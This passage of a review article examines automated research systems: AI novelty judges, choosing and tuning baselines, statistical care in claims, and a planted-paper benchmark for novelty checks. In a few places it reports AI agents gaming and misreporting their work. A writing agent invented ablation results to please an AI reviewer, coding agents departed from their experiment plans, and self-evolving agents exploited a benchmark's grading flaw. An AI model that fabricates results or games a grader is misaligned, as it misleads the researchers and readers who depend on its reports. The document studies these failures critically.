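The usual remedies helped little. Giving judges five abstracts of related work improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and a few judges did better with less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, with maximum reasoning and unlimited searches, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much. The Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's search loop both did worse than the cheapest plain prompt.

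The researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4's verdict was correct without the related abstracts but wrong with them. In some cases, the model matched each part of a new idea to a different paper and dismissed the combination, although reviewers had praised that combination. In others, it recognised an idea from memory but still called it new when none of the five abstracts covered it completely. The prompt probably encouraged this by telling the model to assess novelty in relation to those abstracts. A better prompt would say that the list may be incomplete.

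The experiment may also understate how much a search can help. The researchers excluded everything published after March 1, 2025, more than six months before the deadline, to keep the judges from finding the submissions. This also excluded the most recent competing work.

More importantly, these judges had to say whether an idea was novel enough for a leading conference, or which of two ideas was more novel. Whether a particular paper contains a particular claim is a narrower question, and models seem to do better on it. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, models recognised most disguised copies when given the source. Partial overlap is harder to grade. When Liu and colleagues had three people rate 50 pairs of claims on CLAIMNOV's scale, two annotators gave the same rating only 41% of the time. GPT-4o mini matched the majority rating in 49% of the pairs that had one, and came within one level in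 95%. Both of the model's figures overstate its accuracy because they exclude the pairs on which the annotators were most divided. With this much disagreement, a difference between a 3 and a 4 means very little by itself.

### What misleads the judges

Several studies suggest that AI judges respond to how an idea sounds. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, a collection of 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Models read the earlier work behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. Judges then compared these with the question from the paper.

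For 50 cases, two experts made the same comparison without knowing where the questions came from. They looked at which question was less obvious.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts found many generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers. They thought these questions were worded like research gaps but weren't very original. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that the AI judges give higher scores to this kind of wording.

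The gap between people and models is large, but the experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so neither group's judgments can serve as the correct answer. The scoring also favored GPT-5.5 because it compared the best of the model's five questions with a single question by the authors, which would give the model an advantage even if all six were equally good.

A model may also describe an idea's overlap with earlier work quite well and still give it a middling novelty score. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, gave six models research ideas with related work and asked for a novelty score from 1 to 5. Human experts had already scored the ideas and explained their scores. The models' explanations contained between 60% and 80% of the experts' points, but the models' scores clustered at 3 and 4. Five of the six models never correctly gave a 1 or a 5.

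Schopf and colleagues propose a way around this for models whose internals are accessible. They stop the model after it has reasoned about the idea, and a simple classifier predicts the score from the model's internal activity. The model then writes an explanation to fit that score. This beat the best alternative by 22% on average, but from a very low base. The best result was a macro-F1 of 25 out of 100. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge finds the ideas that deserve each score without including others, averaged over the five scores. Schopf and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that the models contain information their scores don't express. That may be so, but the classifier was also trained on examples of the experts' scores, which a model given only a prompt had not seen.

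An abstract's claims of novelty may also influence the judge. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment in 2021. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" or "an innovative approach". ChatGPT gave these abstracts higher quality scores in all four broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, it was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

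Kousha and Thelwall stress that this doesn't show that the phrases cause higher scores. Researchers with new findings have good reason to call them new, and ChatGPT may have recognised the novelty from the rest of the abstract. Showing cause requires experiments that change only the wording. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in which AI models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to sound more assertive or more cautious about their novelty. AI reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower scores, though the effect varied between models.

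An automated system usually describes its own ideas as novel, so removing words like "first" and "novel" before the judge reads the text is an easy precaution. The same step should remove any name the system has invented, because "QuietStart" sounds more original than "subtracting the noise recorded just before the call".

### Reaching a decision

A novelty judgment is most useful when someone else can check it, which isn't possible if the judge returns only "novel" or a score of 7. A rejection should name an earlier paper, list the claims it covers, and quote the relevant passage from each text. A pass should also name the closest papers and explain what each one lacks.

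The judge should answer the same question under several wordings. The prompts could request a decision on whether the paper covers the claim, a description of what the claim adds to the paper, or, assuming the claim is old, evidence that it is not. A judge that compares two ideas should also receive them in both orders. Using another developer's model for one of the runs is better still, because a prompt that suits one model can mislead another. Repeating a single prompt mainly removes random variation. Sternlicht and colleagues combined six answers per pair, and the prompt still made a large difference.

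For QuietStart, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Closest paper | Ratings with three prompts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the noise recorded just before an animal call | Whale article, 2023 | 5, 5, 4 | Covered; claim only the first use on birdsong |
| Better recognition of birds in windy recordings | Wind preprint, 2025 | 4, 2, 4 | Unclear; a person reads the preprint |
| Applying the subtraction to birdsong | Whale article, 2023 | 3, 2, 2 | Not covered by any paper found |

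A person should decide when some ratings are 3 or lower and others are 4 or higher, or when two models name different papers. A person should also decide on any claim in the title or abstract, even if all the ratings agree, because a mistake there affects the whole paper. The person should read the full text of the earlier paper and write down a verdict before looking at the model's. Otherwise, a persuasive but wrong explanation from the model could influence the person's verdict.

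One person's judgment isn't always enough, because the experts in these studies often disagreed. If two people who know the field read both texts and still reach different conclusions, it is safer to cite the earlier paper, describe the overlap and make the weaker claim. The wind preprint belongs in QuietStart's comparison whatever they decide.

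## Choosing the baselines and deciding what the results allow one to claim

Once a search has found the whale article and the wind preprint, someone still has to get both methods working, run them on the same windy recordings and limit the paper's claims to what the results support. Automated systems often stop before this. The agents in ResearchArena, for example, tended to use older baselines even when they cited newer ones.

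### Why a known baseline goes unrun

The most common reason a baseline can't be run is missing code. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 recommender methods from leading conferences. When code or data were missing, they wrote to the researchers and waited 30 days for a reply, but they got only seven methods to work. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) got five of 13 to work, almost the same share. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) found a link to code in only 21 of 75 papers with experiments.

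An agent can write the missing code itself from the paper's description, but this is hard. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21% in early 2025. On a subset that people also attempted, it scored 27% and the people scored 41%. Today's agents are probably better, but Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results to show by how much.

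The experiment plans in ResearchArena provide a second set of evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted a mismatch when the experiments departed from the plan or the manuscript, for example because a planned baseline never appeared in the code or the agent skipped an ablation. They found mismatches in 17.9% of Claude Code's papers, 20.5% of Codex's and 33.3% of Kimi Code's, or 28 of the 117 papers overall. Since the count includes ablations and other gaps, the number of papers that lost a planned baseline could be anywhere up to 28. There is no count of the baselines that Kimi Code reported without running them. The paper that Zhang and colleagues give as an example has many mismatches between text and code, but their description doesn't identify an invented baseline.

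The evidence is mostly against the idea that a shortage of time or computing power caused these gaps. Kimi Code had the most mismatches but spent the least time, 4.1 hours per paper compared with 13.0 for Claude Code, and Zhang and colleagues note that it didn't use its full computing budget. Kimi Code also planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but overambitious plans can't fully explain the gaps either. Claude Code planned almost twice as many experiments as Codex (10.6 against 5.7) and had slightly fewer mismatches.

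In the hardware test, Codex's review scores fell slightly after a move from one graphics processor to eight faster ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Codex plans the fewest experiments and so had the least use for the extra power, and because Zhang and colleagues measured review scores rather than the choice of baselines. Codex's mismatch rate is stronger evidence, since it was higher on topics that need no graphics processor (33.3%) than on those that do (12.5%). Computing power probably wasn't the main obstacle in ResearchArena, but a lack of it can still rule out a particular baseline, such as one that takes a week to train on a large cluster.

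In some systems, including the first AI Scientist and Jr. AI Scientist, a person supplies the baseline. Miyai and colleagues chose their three starting papers partly because the original authors gave permission and the experiments needed few GPU hours. Those are sensible reasons, but neither depends on whether a method is the strongest available.

Jr. AI Scientist also rewards improvement. After implementing an idea, the system revises the code for up to 50 rounds and stops as soon as the result beats the starting paper, so a stronger baseline would only make that goal harder to reach. The same pressure to improve led to invented results during writing. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablations, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score rose. Anyone who asks such a system for a missing baseline should therefore request the code and logs along with the reported result.

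Two other causes are plausible but untested. The first is a loosely worded rule. ResearchArena's planning rules call for one simple baseline and one "strong/recent" one, but its checklists and reviewers' guidelines call only for "at least 2 meaningful baselines", so a paper with two old methods can pass them. The second is that models may favor older, much-cited methods because these appear so often in their training data. That would explain the old baselines in ResearchArena, but they could also be there because code for older methods is easier to get.

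| Possible cause | What researchers have documented | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| No working code | Fewer than half of the recommender methods in two studies could be made to run | How many generated papers omit a baseline for this reason |
| Time and computing power | Kimi Code skipped work with budget left; faster hardware didn't raise Codex's scores | Whether cost excludes particular recent methods |
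| A supplied baseline | Two systems start from one by design | How often a stronger method was available |
| A reward for improvement | One system stops once it beats its starting paper | Whether such systems avoid strong baselines they know about |
| A loosely worded rule | ResearchArena's checklists ask for two meaningful baselines without repeating that one should be strong or recent | Whether a stricter rule would change the choice |
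| Preference for older work | Agents used older baselines while citing newer ones | Whether the preference comes from the model |

### Weak baselines in human research

Human researchers have long had the same problem. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected a decade of published search engine results on test collections built for TREC, a series of public evaluations in which many groups run their systems on the same queries. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet search showed little sign of having improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system originally entered in TREC.

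The companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, surveyed 108 papers. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published since then on one of the main collections. Anyone could have downloaded it and used it as a baseline. Results did improve on another task, though, which was finding the key pages on a topic.

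Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found something similar when they compared their seven working recommender methods with simple ones, after trying 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, a neural method put the right item in its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 methods.

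Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also describe how weak baselines spread. A new neural method beats a poorly tuned older one, then becomes the standard baseline for the next neural method. Each paper can show an improvement even though none of the methods beats a well-tuned simple one. An automated system that copies its baselines from recent papers would have the same problem.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports the highest share of weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 76 articles that claimed machine learning was better, 60 (79%) had a weak baseline. Many compared a fast, rough machine-learning solution with a slow, precise standard one, although the standard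 method would also run faster at lower precision. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. In another case, machine learning's speedup fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

The two researchers blame limited knowledge of numerical methods and a culture that rewards positive results. Of 60 sampled articles on a technique known to be slower than standard methods, only five mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to be faster. They judged the baselines themselves, but gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure whether it had followed a rule.

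Later studies show little improvement. Shehzad and colleagues found that at least one traditional method consistently outperformed each of the five recent recommenders they tested. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly lower score than another paper had already reported for it. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because some of the better scores may come from a different test setup, and using the best published value for each method favours lucky runs. But in 38.5% of cases, the better score closed at least half the gap to the best known method, which is hard to attribute to luck.

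We can't tell from these numbers whether automated systems do better or worse than people, because nobody has applied the same count to both. The numbers also mostly concern a different failure from the one in the ShapleyPipe case, and a good procedure has to prevent both. Most of the human papers included a relevant baseline but ran it badly or chose a weak version, whereas ShapleyPipe left out the closest paper altogether.

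### Selecting the baselines

Four baselines cover most claims that a new method is better, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | For QuietStart |
|---|---|---|
| The closest prior method | Does the new version improve on the idea it resembles? | Noise subtraction for whale calls |
| The strongest recent method on the same benchmark | Is the new method better than what people can already use? | Training with artificial wind |
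| A simple, well-tuned method | Does the task need anything this complicated? | A plain classifier |
| The new method without its new part | Does the new part cause the gain? | QuietStart without the subtraction |

One run can serve as two baselines. If QuietStart uses the same plain classifier, removing the subtraction leaves that classifier. In other projects, the closest method is also the strongest. The list should still have four entries, with a note wherever two coincide, so readers can see that none was forgotten.

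Baselines should be chosen before the first result, because it is tempting to drop one that beats the new method. The search and the claim-by-claim comparison identify the closest method. The strongest recent method can be found by looking up the benchmark by name, sorting the reported scores and working down from the top, checking that each was obtained under comparable conditions. A public leaderboard helps. Ritzert found fewer outdated scores on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep one, although it also lacked a few recent results.

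Simple baselines are now cheap to produce. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each study had introduced a new deep learning method. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to write one script per attempt, with no graphics processor and at most 30 minutes to run, and made five attempts per task. The typical script matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks. To compare tasks, they measured how much of the published method's lead over a trivial guess the script recovered:

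strength = (simple baseline − trivial guess) / (published method − trivial guess)

The median was 95.5%. If always guessing the most common species were right for 28% of QuietStart's recordings, the plain classifier's strength would be (78 − 28) / (84 − 28), or 89%. The scripts were "simple" only in a loose sense, since nearly a third of those that produced a score used a neural network library, and the agent could read the published score for most tasks. The median strength was below 50% on six tasks. Still, a research system that can run a full project should include this baseline.

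All the methods then need comparable tuning, which means searching for the settings that suit each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control and recommends tuning it with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. Giving every method the same settings is not comparable tuning. Shehzad and colleagues criticise a paper that fixed one important setting at 64 for every model "for a fair comparison", because the best value differs between models. Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method does. *A Thorough Performance Benchmarking on Lightweight Embedding-based Recommender Systems* (2024) cites an experiment in which the worst of the tuned recommenders beat the best of the untuned ones.

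Readers usually can't check how the baselines were tuned. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 94% of the papers it examined don't give the range of settings tried for the baselines, and none gives the best settings found. A paper should state how many settings the researchers tried for each method, which data they used to try them, and how many times they repeated the final run. The researchers should also compare each baseline's score with the one in its original paper. If their score is clearly lower on the same test, the new setup is probably the cause, and they should find the reason before comparing methods.

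### When a baseline can't be run

Suppose the wind preprint was released without code. The first step is to ask the researchers for the code or their saved predictions, which are enough to calculate a score. If they don't answer, an agent can write its own version and use it in the comparison if it reproduces a result from the preprint. If the full comparison needs too much computing power, a smaller one may work, provided that every method runs at the smaller scale and the claim is limited to that scale.

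Quoting the published number comes next. It is sound only under these conditions:

- Both papers use the same version of the data and the same division into training and test sets.
- They calculate the same metric in the same way.
- The methods had the same outside help, such as pretrained models or extra training data.
- Nobody used the test data to choose the settings.
- The table marks the number as quoted and names its source.

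Shehzad and colleagues give a good example of quoting a published score. Their hardware couldn't run one simple method on a large set of book ratings, so they used a score from another study that had divided the data the same way, and explained this in the text. Their work on a music dataset also shows what can go wrong. The published division had let test data leak into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users. After they removed the duplicates and divided the data again, the score of one traditional method rose from 0.182 to 0.234. A table that mixed scores from the two versions would be worthless, even though both versions have the same dataset name.

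One way to test whether two setups match is to rerun a method that both papers include. If the plain classifier gets 78% in QuietStart's experiment and the preprint also reports 78% for it, the quoted 88% is probably comparable. If the preprint instead reports 85%, the setups differ in some way, and the 88% doesn't belong in the same column as QuietStart's results.

Quoting earlier scores is useful when a whole field does it. Lin (2018) describes how each paper in language processing repeated the earlier scores and added its own, so that the tables worked like a leaderboard, whereas researchers working on search engines picked convenient points of comparison. But a quoted score may come from an undertuned method, so it is more reliable for ruling out a claim than for supporting one. A new method that scores below the published number can't claim to be the best, but one that scores above it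 might still lose to the older method once that method is properly tuned.

Sometimes there is no usable number for a baseline. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers explain why they couldn't run a competing method. ResearchArena's agents were supposed to record skipped steps in SKIPPED.md, which helps an auditor, but readers of the paper never see that file. The explanation belongs next to the results table, together with a weaker claim: "We did not compare with training on artificial wind, for which no code is available, and do not know which method is better."

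### What an omitted score does to the claims

Another invented paper is about reading handwritten dates. Its new method adds a calendar check that rejects impossible readings such as February 30. The method reads 84% of the dates in a public benchmark correctly, or 81% without the calendar check. The paper's only baseline, from 2017, scores 80%. The paper leaves out a 2025 method that scores 86%.

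| Claim in the draft | With the 86% included | Wording that the results support |
|---|---|---|
| "The best accuracy on this benchmark" | Fails | "84%, compared with 86% for the 2025 method" |
| "Outperforms existing methods" | Fails as written | "Outperforms the 2017 method, but not the 2025 method" |
| "The calendar check improves accuracy" | Survives, because it rests on the run without the check | "Adding the check to our method raises accuracy from 81% to 84%" |
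| "The first date reader with a calendar check" | Survives unless the 2025 method has one too | "We found no earlier date reader with a calendar check" |
| "Faster than existing methods" | Open until someone times the 2025 method | "Faster than the 2025 method at the same accuracy", if a test confirms it |

The last row needs care. A researcher whose method is less accurate may want to claim that it is faster, but McGreivy and Hakim's review shows that the two methods have to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A smaller version of the 2025 method might read 84% of the dates and be faster than the new one.

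Unequal tuning could make the new method's advantage look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the researchers tried 40 settings for the new method but ran the 2017 method with its default settings. If the older method reaches 83% after the same search, three of the four points came from tuning. Or perhaps the new method had little tuning and would reach 87% with more. Shehzad and colleagues describe a real case of this size. One recommender scored 0.133 with the settings its creators supplied, but another group had obtained 0.173 by tuning it, which is 30% more.

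Then there is chance. Many methods start training from random numbers, so their scores vary from run to run. Suppose the scores above are averages over five runs, and each method's runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The margin of error for a difference between two methods is

2.31 × √(1.5²/5 + 1.5²/5) ≈ 2.2 points

where 2.31 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with five runs each. The four-point lead over the 2017 method is larger than this margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The two-point deficit against the 2025 method is slightly smaller than the margin, so the experiment can't tell which of the two is better. That doesn't restore the claim to be best. It also doesn't show that the methods are equally good, so the right wording is "we could not distinguish our method from the 2025 method". The three points from the calendar check just pass. With only one run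 per method, two equally good methods would differ by two points or more about 35% of the time.

Repeated runs don't remove the luck that comes from the choice of test items, because every run uses the same ones. Many researchers don't report repeated runs at all. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looked at papers using benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers, and found that only 19.8% stated whether the evaluation had been repeated. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about the size of the measurement error.

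Trying many versions makes a chance win even more likely. If a system runs 50 versions of a method, all with a true average of 80% and the same 1.5-point spread, the best single run will score about 83.4% on average. Nearly all of the new method's lead over the 2017 baseline could come from picking the best run. A loop that stops at the first win needs even fewer attempts. If the baseline's recorded score is its true average, an equally good version has a 50% chance of beating it in any one run, so the chance of at least one win in five attempts is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their system's successes may be due to chance.

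*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found this kind of error in agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep whatever scores better on the same benchmark. With one selection method, the agents accepted 71 changes that brought no real improvement, even though the benchmark had 10,000 items. The remedy is to choose the version on one set of data, then run it again several times on test data not used in the choice.

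Large gains need checking too. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reproduced the biggest reported gains from agents that evolve their own instructions with a single added sentence. The sentence exploited a flaw in how the benchmark graded answers, and the gains disappeared once the grading was fixed. Running every baseline with the same sentence would have exposed the problem.

### When only one of the two claims holds

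The novelty claim can fail while the advantage claim holds. Suppose the 2025 method doesn't exist, and 84% is the best score anyone has reached on the date benchmark after fair tuning. Suppose also that a 2018 paper on reading postal addresses already rejected impossible readings by checking them against a list of real streets. The calendar check then applies an existing idea to dates. The new paper can still report that the idea works better for dates than anything tried before, which is useful to people who read dates, but it has to credit the 2018 paper: "We apply the validity check from address reading to handwritten dates, where it outperforms the methods we compared."

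Now suppose the 2025 method does exist and reaches its 86% through more training data, and nobody has published a validity check of any kind. The calendar check is new, but the system containing it isn't the best available. McGreivy and Hakim argue that failing to beat a baseline should not be a reason to reject an article, and ResearchArena's reviewers had instructions not to reject a paper merely because it lacks a record score. An honest version of the paper would present the check as a new idea that adds three points to one system.

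Readers would most like to know whether the check also helps the 2025 method. Armstrong and colleagues warn that improving a poor baseline doesn't show that the same technique would help a better one. The 2025 method may already avoid most impossible dates, in which case the check would add almost nothing. Running that method five times with the check and five times without it would show whether the check helps. If accuracy rises from 86% to 89%, the paper can claim an advantage after all, and the claim will be much better than the draft's.

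## Testing a novelty check with planted and removed papers

An automated research system can only run baselines it has found, and its novelty check is often the last search before the experiments. A useful test of the check needs both ideas that have already been published and ideas that the check should accept, because a program that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the published ideas alone. The test also needs a way to tell whether the check rejected an idea because of the right earlier paper.

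Liu and colleagues designed such a test in October 2026. They rewrite a published paper as a new proposal, plant the original in the reference pool, and run the check. Then they remove the original and run the check again. A good check rejects the proposal when the original is in the pool and accepts it after the original is removed, because no other paper in the pool contains the idea.

### Building the proposals and the pools

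The test has four sets of proposals. For each proposal, a novelty check receives its title, a description of 150 to 400 words, and the titles and abstracts of a pool of earlier papers.

The largest part of the work is disguising published papers. Liu and colleagues took 100 papers that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had picked as spotlights in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each abstract as four proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last. The examples in the table are invented and assume that the whale article's abstract reads, "We measure engine noise in the second before each whale call and subtract it, which raises recognition from 70% to 79%."

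| Level | What changes | The whale article in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the voice, from "we did" to "we will" | "We will measure engine noise in the second before each whale call and subtract it. We expect recognition to rise from 70% to 79%." |
| 2 | All the wording and sentence structure | "Just ahead of every cetacean vocalisation, we plan to sample the sound of nearby vessels and remove it, lifting detection from 70% to 79%." |
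| 3 | The motivation, the order of the contributions and the method's name | "Ports need reliable counts of marine mammals. We will clean each recording with a short stretch of background taken just before the animal is heard." |
| 4 | The theoretical starting point, with vague results instead of numbers | "Background sound changes slowly, so the moments before a call offer free calibration. We will build a recogniser on this principle and expect substantial gains." |

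At levels 3 and 4, the model also had to confirm that the proposal still solved the same core problem with the same core mechanism. At most 2% of a disguise's six-word sequences could appear in the source. The pool contained the source and up to 19 of the closest papers from before March 2026, drawn from the source's reference list and Semantic Scholar's recommendations. The search found no other papers for five sources, so the main results cover the remaining 95 sources and their 380 disguises.

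All the sources first appeared on arXiv after the test's March 2026 cutoff, so Sonnet 4.6, which also served as the judge, couldn't recognise them from memory. Testing a newer model requires collecting newer papers.

The second set contains ideas that the check should accept. Sonnet 4.6 read the abstracts of 30 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and proposed 100 follow-up ideas for each. Claude Opus 4.6 then listed each idea's contributions and looked for them in related papers from before March 2026 and in papers that cited the NeurIPS paper after that date. An idea qualified if at least one of its contributions appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. Of the 3,000 ideas, 407 qualified, and Liu and colleagues drew 400 of them at random. The pools for these ideas are larger, with a median of 174 papers.

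For the third set, Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 100 of these later-published ideas so that each also included the main contribution of one paper from its pool. The right response to each of these hybrid proposals is to accept it and name the paper it borrows from.

The last set comes from real disputes. Liu and colleagues searched about 8,300 ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023 for reviews in which a reviewer traced a contribution to a particular earlier paper. They rewrote 160 of these submissions as level 1 proposals and placed the paper the reviewer cited in a pool with 19 others. ICLR had accepted 62 of the 160 submissions, so a disputed contribution is no reason to reject a whole proposal. These papers are old enough to be in the judge's training data, but without a pool, Sonnet 4.6 named the cited paper first in at most one case.

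### The measures, worked out for one check

The novelty check from the first AI Scientist, running on Sonnet 4.6, gives these results:

- Share caught: it rejected all 380 disguises with the source in the pool, or 100%.
- Share caught with the source named: it named the source for 292 of the 380, or 77%. The check could list up to three papers, and any of them counted.
- Rejections after the source is removed: it still rejected 91 of the 380, or 24%.
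- False alarms: it rejected 207 of the 400 later-published ideas, or 51.8%.

Two differences summarise these figures:

J = share caught − false-alarm rate = 1.00 − 0.52 = 0.48

Δ = share caught − share rejected after removal = 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76

A perfect check scores 1 on both. A check that rejects everything scores 0 on both, and so does one that accepts everything.

The Δ of 0.76 means that about three quarters of the rejections depended on the source paper being present. The check also correctly judged 88 disguises as not novel without naming the source paper, so a researcher would learn that those ideas are old but not which method to compare against.

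### Results for nine checks

Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks, a simplified version of OpenNovelty that they wrote, and their own check, CLAIMNOV. All except AutoResearchClaw, which only compares keywords, used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| Check | Caught, of 380 | Caught and named | Rejected after removal, of 380 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 379 | 359 | 96.0% |
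| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 292 | 91 | 51.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 362 | 31 | 3.8% |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 366 | 18 | 1.5% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | names none | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | names none | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | names none | 0 | 0.0% |

The check by Si and colleagues rejected all 380 proposals when their source papers were present and 359 when those papers were removed, so the sources changed only 21 verdicts. ResearchAgent did worse than chance, rejecting later-published ideas more often than copies.

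AutoResearchClaw shows the opposite failure. It caught 90 of the 100 disguises that changed only the voice and none of the other 300. The stronger disguises had much less effect on the checks that use a language model. CoI-Agent caught 100 at level 1 and 93 at level 4, while CLAIMNOV caught 99 and 92.

ScholarEval, a standalone system that scores an idea against earlier papers, has no rule for rejecting ideas. The zeros come from the threshold that Liu and colleagues chose. With the best threshold for these data, it would catch 359 disguises, with 29.5% false alarms. Liu and colleagues also added the rejection rules for ResearchAgent and the second AI Scientist.

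The test doesn't establish that CLAIMNOV is a better filter than CoI-Agent. Most of each check's false alarms concern ideas derived from the same NeurIPS paper (four of six for CLAIMNOV, 14 of 15 for CoI-Agent). Liu and colleagues report that the two checks are statistically indistinguishable once they group the results by source paper.

A far simpler check also did well. Sonnet 4.6, shown only the one paper nearest to the proposal, caught 378 disguises with 11.8% false alarms. But it accepted only 39 of the 100 hybrid proposals, compared with 91 for CLAIMNOV, because it usually rejected a new idea if even one contribution was borrowed.

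### Accepted ideas with no list of papers to compare against

The results for ideas that pass matter most for baselines, because most existing checks name an earlier paper only when they reject an idea. The hybrids and the disputed submissions show how much information is lost this way. In the table, a paper counts as named only if the check lists it first.

| Check | Hybrids accepted, of 100 | Borrowed paper named | Accepted and named | Disputed: reviewer's paper named | Disputed: accepted and named |
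|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 18 | 23 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| CoI-Agent | 76 | 11 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| Si and colleagues | 0 | 63 | 0 | 47% | 0% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 83 | 68 | 64 | 17% | 12% |
| CLAIMNOV | 91 | 25 | 18 | 21% | 20% |

CoI-Agent correctly accepted 76 hybrids but didn't name the borrowed paper for any of them, even though the method in that paper would be an obvious baseline. CLAIMNOV records earlier papers for the ideas it accepts, but it listed the borrowed paper first for only 18 hybrids.

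Plain search methods could do better than CLAIMNOV's own ranking. When Liu and colleagues kept CLAIMNOV's verdicts but replaced its ranking with the pool paper whose embedding was nearest to the whole proposal, the share of disputed submissions that it accepted with the right paper named rose from 20% to 36%. For the hybrids, BM25 worked best and raised the number from 18 to 67, while embedding search lowered it to 7. This gap is partly due to the design, because Liu and colleagues borrowed from papers that ranked between fifth and fifteenth by embedding, and the hybrids state the borrowed contribution explicitly, which suits keyword matching.

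A researcher choosing baselines can look at more than one paper, so the next table shows how often the right paper is among the first five.

| Ranking | Disputed submissions | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 72% | 66% |
| BM25 | 72% | 96% |
| CLAIMNOV | 53% | 42% |

The disputed submissions have pools of only 20 papers, so five papers picked at random would include the right one 25% of the time. Still, this suggests an easy way to repair any existing system by saving the top five papers from both searches, whatever the verdict, and giving them to the step that plans the experiments. The check by Si and colleagues rejects nearly everything, but it identified the reviewer's paper more often than any other check, so it could also help someone who ignored its verdicts.

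The percentages for disputed submissions are rough because the model that extracted the disputes often made mistakes. Three annotators checked 100 of them, and the majority judged only 40 to be real disputes linked to the right paper. CLAIMNOV was appropriately lenient with submissions that ICLR had accepted, rejecting 3% of them, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent, 53% for the first AI Scientist and 81% for Si and colleagues.

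### How far the scores apply to real ideas

The false-alarm rates are accurate only if the later-published ideas are new, and many of them may not be. Annotators compared 45 of these ideas with the 20 nearest papers in their pools, with one annotator per idea, and found that an earlier paper had already done substantially the same thing in 17 cases. With an adjustment for how Liu and colleagues picked the sample, this suggests that about 60% of the 400 ideas are new. Some of the false alarms were therefore correct rejections.

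Even so, the strictest checks rejected many ideas that were new. Of the 28 ideas that the annotators confirmed as new, Si and colleagues' check rejected 24 and the first AI Scientist's rejected 11. CLAIMNOV rejected two and CoI-Agent rejected none.

But in the same audit, CLAIMNOV accepted all 17 ideas that the annotators considered already done, while CoI-Agent rejected two of them. The annotators also judged 15 other generated ideas that a model had matched to an earlier paper, and agreed that nine were already done. A version of CLAIMNOV that retrieves fewer claims rejected one of the nine, while a judge that read the eight nearest abstracts rejected seven.

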